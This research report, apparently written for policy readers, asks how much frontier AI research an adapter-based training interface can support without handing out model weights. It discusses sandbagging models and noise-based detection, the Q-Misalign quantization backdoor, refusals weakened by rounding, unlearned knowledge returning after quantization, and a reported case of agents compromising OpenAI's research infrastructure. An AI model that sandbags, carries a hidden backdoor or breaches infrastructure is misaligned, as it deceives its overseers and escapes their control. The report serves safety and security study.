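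Researchers who study editing itself mostly use older, smaller models in place of frontier models. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgments. Its main experiments use GPT-2 XL, now seven years old, with a smaller ROME experiment on Llama-2-7b. Such models are good enough for comparing methods, but a claim about how a frontier model stores moral judgments would have to be tested on that model.

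Editing is also a security problem because someone could secretly alter a model's facts. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the rank-one update that ROME makes to a weight matrix. An investigator checking a protected model for tampering would have to examine its weights or have the server do so.

### Quantization

Companies usually store weights at 16 bits each while they train a model and often use fewer bits when they run it. At 4 bits, a model with 100 billion weights takes about 50 gigabytes instead of 200.

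Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a standard formula in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. For a group of weights *w* and *N* bits,

*Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)*

Take the four weights −0.80, 0.33, 0.14 and 0.04. The largest has size 0.80, so the step Δ is 0.80/8 = 0.1.

| Weight | Divided by Δ | Stored integer | Value after plain rounding | Value with error correction |
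|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The computer stores the four integers and one copy of Δ. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give an output of −0.29 and the rounded ones give −0.40, because the rounding errors all have the same sign.

The last column uses the idea behind GPTQ, a method by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022). GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts those it hasn't reached yet to make up for each error. How it divides the adjustment depends on how the layer's inputs vary together, which it measures on sample text. If the four inputs are always equal, it works like this:

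1. −0.80 becomes −0.8, with no error.
2. 0.33 becomes 0.3, which is 0.03 too low. GPTQ adds 0.015 to each of the last two weights, making them 0.155 and 0.055.
3. 0.155 becomes 0.2, which is 0.045 too high. GPTQ subtracts this from the last weight, leaving 0.010.
4. 0.010 becomes 0.

The output is now −0.30, almost the same as the original. The third weight ends up further from its old value than plain rounding would have left it, but the goal is to preserve the layer's output. Frantar and colleagues reduced the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits each in about four GPU-hours, with negligible loss of accuracy.

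The rounding errors from quantization are scattered over the whole matrix, so an adapter can't represent them, for the same reason it can't represent a pruned model.

#### Training with quantization in the loop

A company can also prepare a model for rounding during training. In quantization-aware training, the forward pass uses rounded weights. The backward pass ignores the rounding, because the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere and would give no useful gradient. The optimizer then updates a high-precision copy of the weights, which the next step rounds again. Over time the weights move to values that still work after rounding.

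Researchers can't do this on Tinker because they would have to change the forward pass. They could use a closely related method, QLoRA, which trains an ordinary adapter on top of an already quantized base model. The API calls would stay the same, and the company would only have to add the quantized model to the ones it offers.

QLoRA may even be the better choice for reinforcement learning. In *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that quantization-aware reinforcement learning harmed learning on maths problems, while QLoRA and rounding after training both led to better results. Quantization-aware reinforcement learning is still changing, however. *QaRL* (2026) tries to stabilize it by suppressing the errors that rounding causes while the model generates its attempts.

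#### Does it have to be the final model?

Researchers can develop new methods on open models, as they did with GPTQ. But to measure how much performance a particular model loses when it is pruned or quantized, they need that model, because the amount lost changes during training.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) reports the percentage by which quantization raised the loss of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the increase stayed roughly constant for most of an 11-trillion-token run, then grew sharply in the final stage as the learning rate fell. A team that used a checkpoint from just before that stage to estimate the increase for the final model would have badly underestimated it, even though the checkpoint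 had been through nearly all of the training.

The learning-rate schedule seems to affect the quantization penalty more than the amount of training data does, although earlier studies had attributed the penalty to growing amounts of data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on between roughly 10 and 100 billion tokens, and all of them had a similar penalty once the learning rate had fallen.

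Later in SmolLM3's training, the penalty fell with training on longer texts, rose a lot with mid-training on reasoning, and fell again in the next two stages. The released model, a weighted average of two checkpoints, had a smaller penalty than either.

Reinforcement learning may make models more sensitive to quantization. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) compared two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and another that learned by imitating a stronger model. With 3-bit weights, QwQ's accuracy on a set of 120 competition maths problems fell by 15.0%, and the other model's fell by 10.0%. The gap was wider when the researchers rounded the keys and values that attention stores, with falls of 16.7% and 8.3%. Different companies trained the two models, so reinforcement learning may not be the whole explanation.

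A company therefore has to quantize and test the model it will actually run. The engineers who deploy the model can quantize it once with an established method, so researchers don't need the weights. If the engineers list the quantized model as another base model, safety researchers can test it by sampling from it.

### What rounding does to safety training

Quantization could weaken refusals without anyone noticing, because developers usually check a quantized model by measuring how well it still predicts text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that models could pass this check and still become significantly less safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

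It is unclear how often this happens. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety, while results for rounding after training are inconclusive. One of those studies reported that moderate rounding may improve resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The paper also notes that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods than smaller ones. Tests on small models used in place of larger ones may therefore exaggerate the problem.

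A change in refusals also doesn't show that rounding itself caused it, because any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. The natural control is a model with random perturbations matched to the rounding errors. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) makes this comparison.

*Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes Q-Misalign, an attack that prepares a model to behave well in full precision but become malicious after quantization. Anyone who tests a model through an interface should therefore ask which precision the server uses and whether the product uses the same one.

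#### Unlearned knowledge can come back

The evidence is much clearer for unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, the unlearned models kept 21% of the target knowledge on average, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. In one case, quantization undid nearly all of the unlearning, raising the figure from 13% to about 89%.

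Suppose unlearning moves the second of the four weights above from 0.33 to 0.31. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) calls this bucket collapse. If weights lie at random positions between rounding boundaries, a move of 0.02 with a rounding step of 0.1 changes the stored value only 20% of the time. Unlearning methods usually make very small changes to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that common benchmarks use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of Llama-3-8B.

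*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) confirms the effect but finds that it is smaller. Models that had unlearned the news articles kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge before 4-bit rounding and about 54% after it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted knowledge. It helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes training an adapter instead, arguing that a low-rank update concentrates the change and that a larger scaling factor can make it big enough to survive rounding.

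If that is right, unlearning experiments on an adapter-based interface will understate how large the problem is after full-parameter training. They could miss it completely if the server rounds the base weights but keeps *B* and *A* separate at higher precision, because rounding then never touches the unlearning update. If a company plans to merge the adapter into the model, a fair test would be to merge it first, round the result, and then ask the model about the forgotten material.

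### Adding noise to find hidden abilities

A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do during a test. Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes it perform worse, but in a sandbagging model the noise may disrupt the concealment before it damages the ability, which raises the score. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested this by repeating multiple-choice tests with increasing amounts of noise. Scores could rise in models that the researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag. The researcher needs permission to change the weights but does not need to see them.

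Noise gave weaker results in a stricter test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were hiding abilities. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. After the game, the researchers added noise to both. The ratio of a model's best score at any noise level to its score without noise averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they weren't.

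The difference was statistically significant, but too small and irregular to identify a sandbagger. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two tests, yet noise often helped almost as much when Cedar had the password and was not sandbagging. The same researchers had typically seen noise double the scores of models that were only told to sandbag in the prompt. Noise therefore seems to work best on the crudest form of sandbagging. It also takes a lot of compute, because the team has to repeat every test at many noise levels with several random seeds.

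Adding noise to activations is an alternative. The post *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* compares this to making a person drunk. It also describes an earlier study, Poser, which tested strategies for identifying which of two models was secretly misaligned when both gave the same answers. Adding noise was the most effective strategy tested.

Taylor and colleagues added their noise through LoRA adapters, so their experiment is close to what an adapter-based interface allows. But a new Tinker adapter adds no noise, because its *B* starts at zero. It would be cleanest to upload a random *B*. Without an upload call, a researcher could take one Adam step on meaningless text with a learning rate far above normal, which moves nearly every entry of *B* by about the same amount. The direction of the change would depend on the text, so this isn't pure noise, and the researcher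 should repeat it with different texts.

Ordinary training did better than noise in the same study, and the interface already supports it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a company that wants to know how dangerous its model could be, since it needs to measure the model's full ability whether or not the model was sandbagging.

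The demonstration has to come from the test the model sandbags on. Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not raise its score on them. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself when to sandbag.

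## How much frontier research needs more than the interface offers

How much an adapter-based interface protects depends on how many of a company's researchers still need direct access to the weights. The company can watch a few such researchers closely, but if half of its researchers need direct access, the interface protects very little. Sorting methods one at a time doesn't show how many researchers could move to the interface.

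No one has published a breakdown of a frontier company's research by the access each project needs, and outsiders would struggle to produce one. METR had unusually deep access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers. A list of projects and the models they run on would be sensitive for the same reason.

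### Papers, people and compute give different answers

Here, a project needs more than the interface offers if it reads or changes something the existing calls don't cover and has to use a model that the company must protect. Most pretraining experiments meet only the first condition, because they run on small models. A project still counts if the company could support it later by building a new server-side operation.

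The choice of denominator can matter more than any of this. For example, a hypothetical company might have 100 researchers who publish 20 safety papers a year.

| Group | Papers | Researchers | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability team | 8 | 10 | 1% |
| Operators of the final training run | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 12 | 85 | 49% |

If only the first two groups need the weights, they account for 40% of papers, 15% of researchers and 51% of compute. Outsiders can count papers most easily, and companies have begun to publish compute figures. But a company that wants fewer people and agents to be able to copy its model should mainly count researchers or their time.

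Those two can also differ. Suppose each of the 100 researchers needs the weights on one working day in twenty. Every researcher then needs access, but only for 5% of their time. If the company grants access a day at a time, about five people have it on a typical day, compared with all 100 if access is permanent.

### Redwood Research's guesses

In October 2025, about a week after Tinker's launch, Redwood Research published *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*. The post considers it plausible that the majority of research and engineering inside AI companies, "perhaps the vast majority", could go ahead without access to the weights of powerful models. It also offers what it calls an informed guess that 90% of the researchers at frontier companies whose work involves fine-tuning run their scripts on machines that can read the weights. The first estimate is also an informed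 guess, because the post supports it with a breakdown of research but no data.

| Kind of work | What Redwood Research expects it to need |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithms, new training environments, effects of training on personality | Mostly the interface |
| Performance engineering | Usually an early checkpoint of a large model |
| Pretraining | Mostly small models |
| New optimizers | Small models or early checkpoints |
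| Quantization | Possibly the final model |
| Interpretability and other work on model internals | The frontier model's weights |

The estimate therefore covers the interface and weaker models together. An estimate of how much research fits the interface alone would be lower.

Performance engineering means making a model train or run faster on given hardware. An early checkpoint is usually enough for this work, because a chip takes about as long to multiply two matrices whatever numbers they contain. The exceptions are cases where speed depends on what the model has learned. In a mixture-of-experts model, how evenly tokens are spread over the experts may change between the early checkpoint and the finished model. Some methods speed up text generation by having a small model predict the next few tokens and the large one check them, and the gain depends on how often the predictions are right.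 Engineers can tune most of the code on the early checkpoint and leave a final timing test to whoever operates the finished model, though they will still learn the architecture.

Redwood Research adds that pretrained models may not be very dangerous if reinforcement learning supplies much of a model's ability. That would make it easier to accommodate pretraining researchers. But a thief with enough compute could do the reinforcement learning too, so a company shouldn't relax its protection of large pretrained models on this argument alone.

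The estimate also depends on which weights count as "dangerous." Redwood Research suggests including those of any model more capable than the models available in October 2025. Openly released models have very probably passed that level since, and restricting access to a model that anyone can download achieves nothing. It makes more sense to raise the threshold as the best open model improves, which would also let researchers use more of the company's older models as stand-ins.

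Most of the breakdown is consistent with later evidence. The clearest correction concerns optimizers, because the best optimizer for fine-tuning can depend on how the protected model was pretrained. The breakdown also leaves out the engineers who operate the final training run and the product's servers. These engineers need direct access whether or not their work counts as research.

Redwood Research argues that an interface would be a big win even if 10% of researchers still needed the weights, because the company could concentrate its attention on those researchers. The 10% is an example, not an estimate. That attention is scarce. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and that people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

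### Safety papers

For safety research, at least, Bucknall and Trager have counted papers by how their authors accessed the model. In the first week of April 2023, they collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, added papers that cited those, and filtered both groups by hand, which left 66 papers. They also recorded each paper's topic. They called a model "internal" if the paper's authors or their organisation had built it.

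| Topic | Internal model | API | Open model | Several kinds of access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Interpretability accounts for 25 of the 66 papers, or 38%. Interpretability on an internal model accounts for 14, or 21%.

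The 38% overstates how much research an interface would prevent, because nine of the 25 papers used only open models and could still be written. The 21% excludes those papers, but it counts a paper on a tiny model that a company trained just for that paper the same as one on its flagship model. Most interpretability research at the time used toy models, so the number of papers that needed a protected model may be far below 14.

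The 21% could also be too low. It leaves out 18 papers on internal models in the other three areas, and some of that work needs more than the interface offers. For example, some alignment research uses a training loss that compares activations, and many attacks in robustness research use gradients. Nearly three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model. Most of those projects could probably use adapters, but a few would give misleading results without full-parameter training.

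Counting what researchers used also doesn't measure what they needed. People inside companies may have used the weights simply because they had them. Outside companies, the count understates need, because projects that nobody could start produced no papers. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access had influenced which projects they took on.

The mix of topics also depends on how the two researchers found papers. They took OpenAI's papers from four tags on its website, including "interpretability", and Google DeepMind's from two tags, one of which combined verification, fairness and interpretability. They took every paper from the smaller companies. Different tags would have given a different share, and a search of published papers misses research that companies keep private.

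#### Company papers alone

Only 37 of the 66 papers came mainly from company researchers. Bucknall and Trager don't break those 37 down by topic, but their other figures limit how many could be among the 14 interpretability papers on internal models. Company researchers wrote 26 of the 32 papers on internal models, so others wrote six. If all six were about interpretability, company researchers wrote 8 of the 14, and if none were, they wrote all 14. Interpretability papers on internal models therefore make up between 22% and 38% of the company papers, compared with 21% of the whole sample.

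#### Bringing the count up to date

The count predates most of today's research on AI agents and reasoning models. Anyone with a newer sample of papers can repeat the sum with three numbers:

*share = i × p + (1 − i) × q*

Here *i* is the fraction of papers about interpretability, *p* is the fraction of those that need a protected model, and *q* is the fraction of the other papers that need both a protected model and more than the existing calls provide. In the 2023 figures, *i* = 0.38 and *p* = 0.56. If *q* is zero, the result is 21%.

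Suppose interpretability now makes up a quarter of company safety papers, 80% of those interpretability papers need the protected model, and 5% of the other papers need more than the interface's calls. Then about 24% of company safety papers need more than the interface offers. That is close to the 2023 figure, although the papers that make up the share are quite different. If only 40% of the interpretability papers need the protected model, the share falls to about 14%.

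It is unclear whether *p* will rise or fall. Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned towards practical problems, and this raises *p* because some of those problems concern only the companies' own models. Better open models lower it. There is a stronger case that *q* will rise. Many of the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed already thought evaluations should go beyond behaviour, and teams that study behaviour now sometimes use monitors that read activations.

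### Researcher time

Companies leave much of their capabilities research unpublished, so there is little about it in papers. The best available description of that work is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists over sixty tasks based on a literature review and brainstorming. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but the ratings don't measure how many hours a task takes or which model it needs.

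The tasks fall into six phases, each of which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) summarises in one verb. The last column of the table is this report's assessment, based on the kinds of access discussed so far. Neither organisation has made such an assessment.

| Phase | What it includes | Who would need a protected model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Nobody |
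| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Nobody |
| Build | Code and datasets | Almost nobody, since a small model is enough to test most code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Operators of the largest runs and of the product's servers |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | People studying the protected model's internals |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Nobody |

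Weights matter mainly in two of the six phases, but that doesn't mean a third of research needs them, because some phases take much longer than others and much of the work in those two phases needs no weights. For example, monitoring a training run mostly involves reading charts and logs, and analysing an evaluation mostly involves reading text.

The share of research that needs more than the interface also depends on whether one counts tasks or projects. An interpretability researcher might spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week computing things from a protected model and the other 30 reading, writing code and discussing results. Counted by task, 25% of that researcher's time requires the weights, but counted by project all of it does, because the other 30 hours are pointless without those 10. A company can make the 25% figure the relevant one by having the researcher test the code on an open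 model and run it on the protected one in short, supervised sessions.

Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development, such as pretraining and post-training, but decided against it because tasks like writing experiment code would appear under every stage. That choice makes sense for measuring automation but is inconvenient for measuring access, because the same task can require a frontier model in one project and a toy model in another.

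#### Agents now do most of the hours

OpenAI used the six phases to classify the work of its coding agents between January and August 2026. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. Every category grew, notably technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

These figures show that agents use most of their tokens in the phases where access to machines can become an issue, but not how people divide their time. Some of this work is fixing research infrastructure. OpenAI says its agents are particularly good at that, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. If a company adopted an interface and a small group ran the training servers for everyone, other researchers and their agents would have less infrastructure to fix.

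The term "researcher" is also broad in OpenAI's data, covering everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A narrower definition would give interpretability and other specialist teams a larger share.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing OpenAI's November follow-up, reports that the daily average reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher in October. At that ratio, agents account for about 85% of all hours worked. Running time is a fair measure of how long a process could have access to something it might copy, though it isn't the same as useful work.

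Suppose people need the weights for 10% of their hours and agents for 2%. The share of all hours is then

*(1 × 10% + 5.7 × 2%) / 6.7 = 3.2%*

Agents would still account for 53% of the hours with access, so a company that counted only its human researchers would miss more than half of the exposure.

The same follow-up has some evidence that researchers value being able to use frontier models. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Using a frontier model as an assistant only requires sampling from it, which the interface allows and a restriction on weights doesn't have to prevent.

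#### How a company could measure it

Anthropic already has most of what is needed for a proper count. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, as IT之家 reports, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI does. The Rundown AI notes that the resulting index weights tasks by human working time.

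Anthropic could add a question about access to each of the 378 categories and combine the answers using the same category weights. The result would be the share of researcher time that needs more than the interface offers. An AI's ratings of access would need checking, but they are easier to check than ratings of automation, because the company's machines can log which jobs load which model weights. The logs would show what access researchers use, and a sample of projects could then show how many could have been done with less.

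Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could verify such a figure and publish it without naming any project.

### Compute

Published breakdowns of compute mostly divide it by purpose. Anthropic measured how its compute was divided between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. Both categories include work that fits the interface and work that doesn't, so the split doesn't show how much compute goes to each kind of access. According to IT之家, Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute doesn't reflect the total effort. For the same reason, interpretability looks far smaller when measured by compute than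 by number of papers.

OpenAI has published more useful information on how an actual restriction affected one class of models. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under OpenAI's risk framework, and the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments.

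In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying amounts, but these percentages determine their proportions. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the restriction:

1. They lost 59.2 units and kept 40.8.
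2. Other models gained 85% of 59.2, or about 50.3 units.
3. Since that was a rise of 17.2%, other models had started with 50.3 / 0.172, or about 293 units.

| Workload | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |
| Astra-class share of the total | 25% | 11% |

Total allocation fell by only about 2%, so researchers found other uses for most of the compute within days. This is some evidence against the fear that restricting the best model would leave a company's machines idle.

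The offset is much weaker evidence about the value of the research. A company that has already paid for its GPUs will use them for the next-best project even if that project is worth far less, so we would expect a large offset whether the lost research was worth a little or a lot. OpenAI mentions reports of researchers "finding other uses" for the compute. Some may have run the same experiment on another model, which would show that a stand-in was good enough, but others may have started something unrelated, which would not show this.

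The baseline was also unusual because, between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs in Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. The end of those tests could explain part of the later fall. Astra-class work had already fallen before the week in question, so its normal share was probably above 25%.

The restriction was also unlike an adapter-based interface. Researchers could keep using Astra if they moved to a more secure environment, though many may have needed more than a week to do so. They could probably have done much of the work that stopped through an adapter-based interface, since such interfaces are best suited to reinforcement learning. The 25% and 11% measure how much compute went to the restricted class of models, and only part of that work would need more than the interface offers.

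### What a slower interface would cost

A project that fits the interface may still run less efficiently through it. Redwood Research says it doesn't know whether this way of training is less efficient than running code next to the weights. Each step needs messages over the network, and researchers have less freedom to optimise the computation. Redwood expects AI agents to put more work into computational efficiency as they take over research, which would make the lost flexibility matter more. However, a shared server can gain efficiency by processing many people's adapters in one batch.

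A simple model of research gives a sense of the stakes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

*progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

If the interface makes every experiment use 10% more compute, the same machines do about 9% less work, and progress slows by about 4%. If every experiment used a custom loss, which takes 1.5 times as much arithmetic on Tinker, progress would slow by about 17%. If batching let the same machines do 20% more work, progress would speed up by about 9%. A modest inefficiency that affects everybody can therefore slow progress as much as excluding a fair number of projects.

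The formula also shows why neither labour nor compute is enough alone. If a company cancelled projects that used 10% of its labour and 2% of its compute, and left those people and machines idle, progress would slow by about 6.5%. If it moved them to other projects, the formula would show no loss, because it treats every hour of work as interchangeable. That assumption is least believable for safety research. If the cancelled project was the only way to find out why a model tried to hide a forbidden action, extra work on another subject wouldn't replace it.

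### A range for each count

The ranges below combine the published figures with assumptions. They cover work that needs a protected model and more than the existing calls provide.

| What one counts | Share | Low end assumes | High end assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety papers | 5–45% | 8 of 37 papers were interpretability on an internal model, and a quarter of those models needed protection | 14 of 37 were, all the models needed protection, and so did a fifth of the other company papers on internal models |
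| Researcher time | 5–25% | 5% of staff study internals and 5% operate large runs and servers, and each group needs the weights half the time | The groups are 15% and 10% of staff and need the weights all the time |
| Compute for experiments | 5–25% | The protected model gets 11%, and half of that work fits the interface | It gets 50%, and half of that work fits |
| All research compute | 30–80% | Final training runs take a quarter of the total, and 5% of the rest needs more than the interface | They take three quarters, and 25% of the rest needs more |

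The range based on papers starts from the firmest evidence, but the data is old and covers a kind of research that is unusually likely to need access to model internals, so it shouldn't be applied to a whole company. The staff shares behind the time range are guesses, made wide enough that a company would probably fall within them. The time range is consistent with Redwood Research's view that most work could be done without access to powerful models' weights.

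For experiments, the 11% comes from OpenAI's reinforcement learning workloads in one abnormal week, and the 50% allows for the possibility that a protected model has a much larger share in normal times. The last row is high almost entirely because it includes final training runs. A small group of operators can handle those, so access to the weights could be limited to very few people even if the figure were 80%.

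Agents could raise or lower the share of research hours that need the weights. It will fall as agents do more of the work if they mostly write code and read logs, but it will rise if companies start using thousands of agents to study the internals of their newest models. That would also increase the number of processes that could copy a model.

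## Extending the interface without handing over weights

The estimates of how much research needs more than the interface are all based on today's calls. A company can lower them by adding calls that each have the server run a fixed computation on the weights. The most important property of a new call is what it returns. Some calls return only the text, log-probabilities and names of stored models that researchers already get, while others return numbers from inside the model.

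### Additions that return nothing new

A researcher can test a pruned, rounded or noisy model without seeing its weights. The server makes the altered model, stores it and returns a name that the researcher can use for sampling or training, as with any other base model.

No company has published the cost of building such calls, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement based on how much of the server would have to change to support each one.

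| Addition | What the researcher sends | What it admits | What stays excluded | Engineering work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer menu | An optimizer's name and settings | Comparing known optimizers on the protected model | New update rules | Small for most, larger for Muon with full-parameter training |
| Pruning by recipe | A model, a named method, the share of weights to remove | Testing how a pruned model behaves | New ways of choosing weights | Moderate |
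| Quantization by recipe | A model or adapter, a named method, the number of bits | Testing refusals and unlearning after rounding | New rounding methods | Small if the company already quantizes its products |
| Noise | A model, a noise level, the layers to disturb | Sandbagging tests, controls for quantization | Noise patterns the researcher designs | Small |
| Combining adapters | Names of stored adapters, a multiplier for each | Averaging, scaling or subtracting adapters | Adapters made elsewhere | Small |
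| Adapter upload | An adapter file | Adapters computed elsewhere | Edits that need the model's activations to compute | Small to build, hard to secure |

Wanda prunes a model by zeroing some weights and leaving the others unchanged, so the server can store each pruned model as a mask with one bit per weight and apply it when loading the model. For a model with 70 billion weights, the mask takes 8.75 GB, while a full copy at 2 bytes per weight takes 140 GB. Each pruned model still needs its own space in memory while anyone is sampling from it, so the company should limit how many altered models run at once.

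A quantization call should accept an adapter along with a base model, merge the two, and round the merged weights. Researchers could then check whether knowledge removed by unlearning returns after rounding. The server could also make a control by adding random noise, the same size as the rounding errors, to a second copy of the merged model.

When a call adds noise to the weights, the researcher should set the noise level relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, because an absolute level means little to someone who can't see them. The server should choose the random seed and keep it private. The researcher can still repeat a test by asking for the same noisy model by name.

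A single call that scales and adds stored adapters would let researchers use the running-average teacher in MIT's self-distillation method and run Luong and Chen's test of scaled-up adapters against backdoors.

The server has to combine the products *BA*, because averaging *B* and *A* separately gives a different answer. Suppose one adapter has *B* = 1 and *A* = 1, and another has *B* = −1 and *A* = −1. Both products are 1, so their average is 1. But *B* and *A* each average 0, so multiplying the averages gives 0. The server can avoid this by placing the two adapters side by side in one larger adapter, though two adapters of rank 32 then need rank 64.

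Adapter upload has the same form as the other extensions in this group, but a carefully designed adapter could expose activations through the log-probabilities. Researchers who mostly want to average or rescale adapters they trained on the server can use the combining call, which doesn't require an upload.

### How much leaves the server

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 70-billion-parameter model represents a statement as true or false. The model has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per token, and the test texts contain 10,000 tokens. The server could train a probe and return its accuracy, or it could return every activation and let the researcher train the probe. The second option sends

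10,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 13.1 GB

| What leaves the server | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy figure, to the nearest percent | 1 byte | Less than a billionth of a percent |
| One log-probability per token, at 4 bytes | 40 kB | 0.00003% |
| All activations from one layer | 164 MB | 0.1% |
| All activations from 80 layers | 13.1 GB | 9% |
| The weights | 140 GB | 100% |

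At about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the activations would take up more space than the weights.

The amount of data an interface returns is only a rough measure of how much it reveals about the model's weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that returned activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct a model's parameters. A gigabyte of activations may therefore be much more useful for stealing a model than a gigabyte of generated text.

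The sensible rule is for the server to do the computation and return a summary. For probes, the summary can be the accuracy rounded to the nearest percent. Rounding removes almost no information, because a probe that is right on 90% of 1,000 held-out texts already has a sampling error of about one percentage point. At that precision, a researcher could train 10,000 probes and receive only about 8 kB of results.

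A summary of activations protects the model only if it covers enough data, since the average of one activation is that activation. The server should set a minimum number of texts for each request and choose which texts to hold out.

### Additions that return results from inside the model

Most interpretability methods can follow the same rule.

| Addition | What comes back | What it admits | What stays excluded | Engineering work |
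|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Accuracy on held-out texts | Testing whether a layer carries some information | The direction the probe found | Small |
| Patching and ablation | Changes in chosen log-probabilities | Finding which parts affect an answer | The activations moved or removed | Moderate |
| Steering | Text from the steered model | Testing whether a direction changes behaviour | The steering vector | Moderate |
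| Training with a listed activation loss | The value of the loss | Circuit breaking and similar methods | Losses the researcher invents | Moderate |
| Feature or neuron labels | The most active labels on a text | Audits and investigations of incidents | The vectors behind the labels | Large, since each new model needs labels |
| Influence scores | A ranking of training documents | Tracing behaviour to data | Gradients | Large |
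| Weight statistics | Sizes, distances and counts | Comparing how training methods change weights | Individual weights and directions | Small |
| Limited activations | Raw values from one layer, up to a cap | Trying out a new analysis | Bulk collection | Small to build, but much more exposure |

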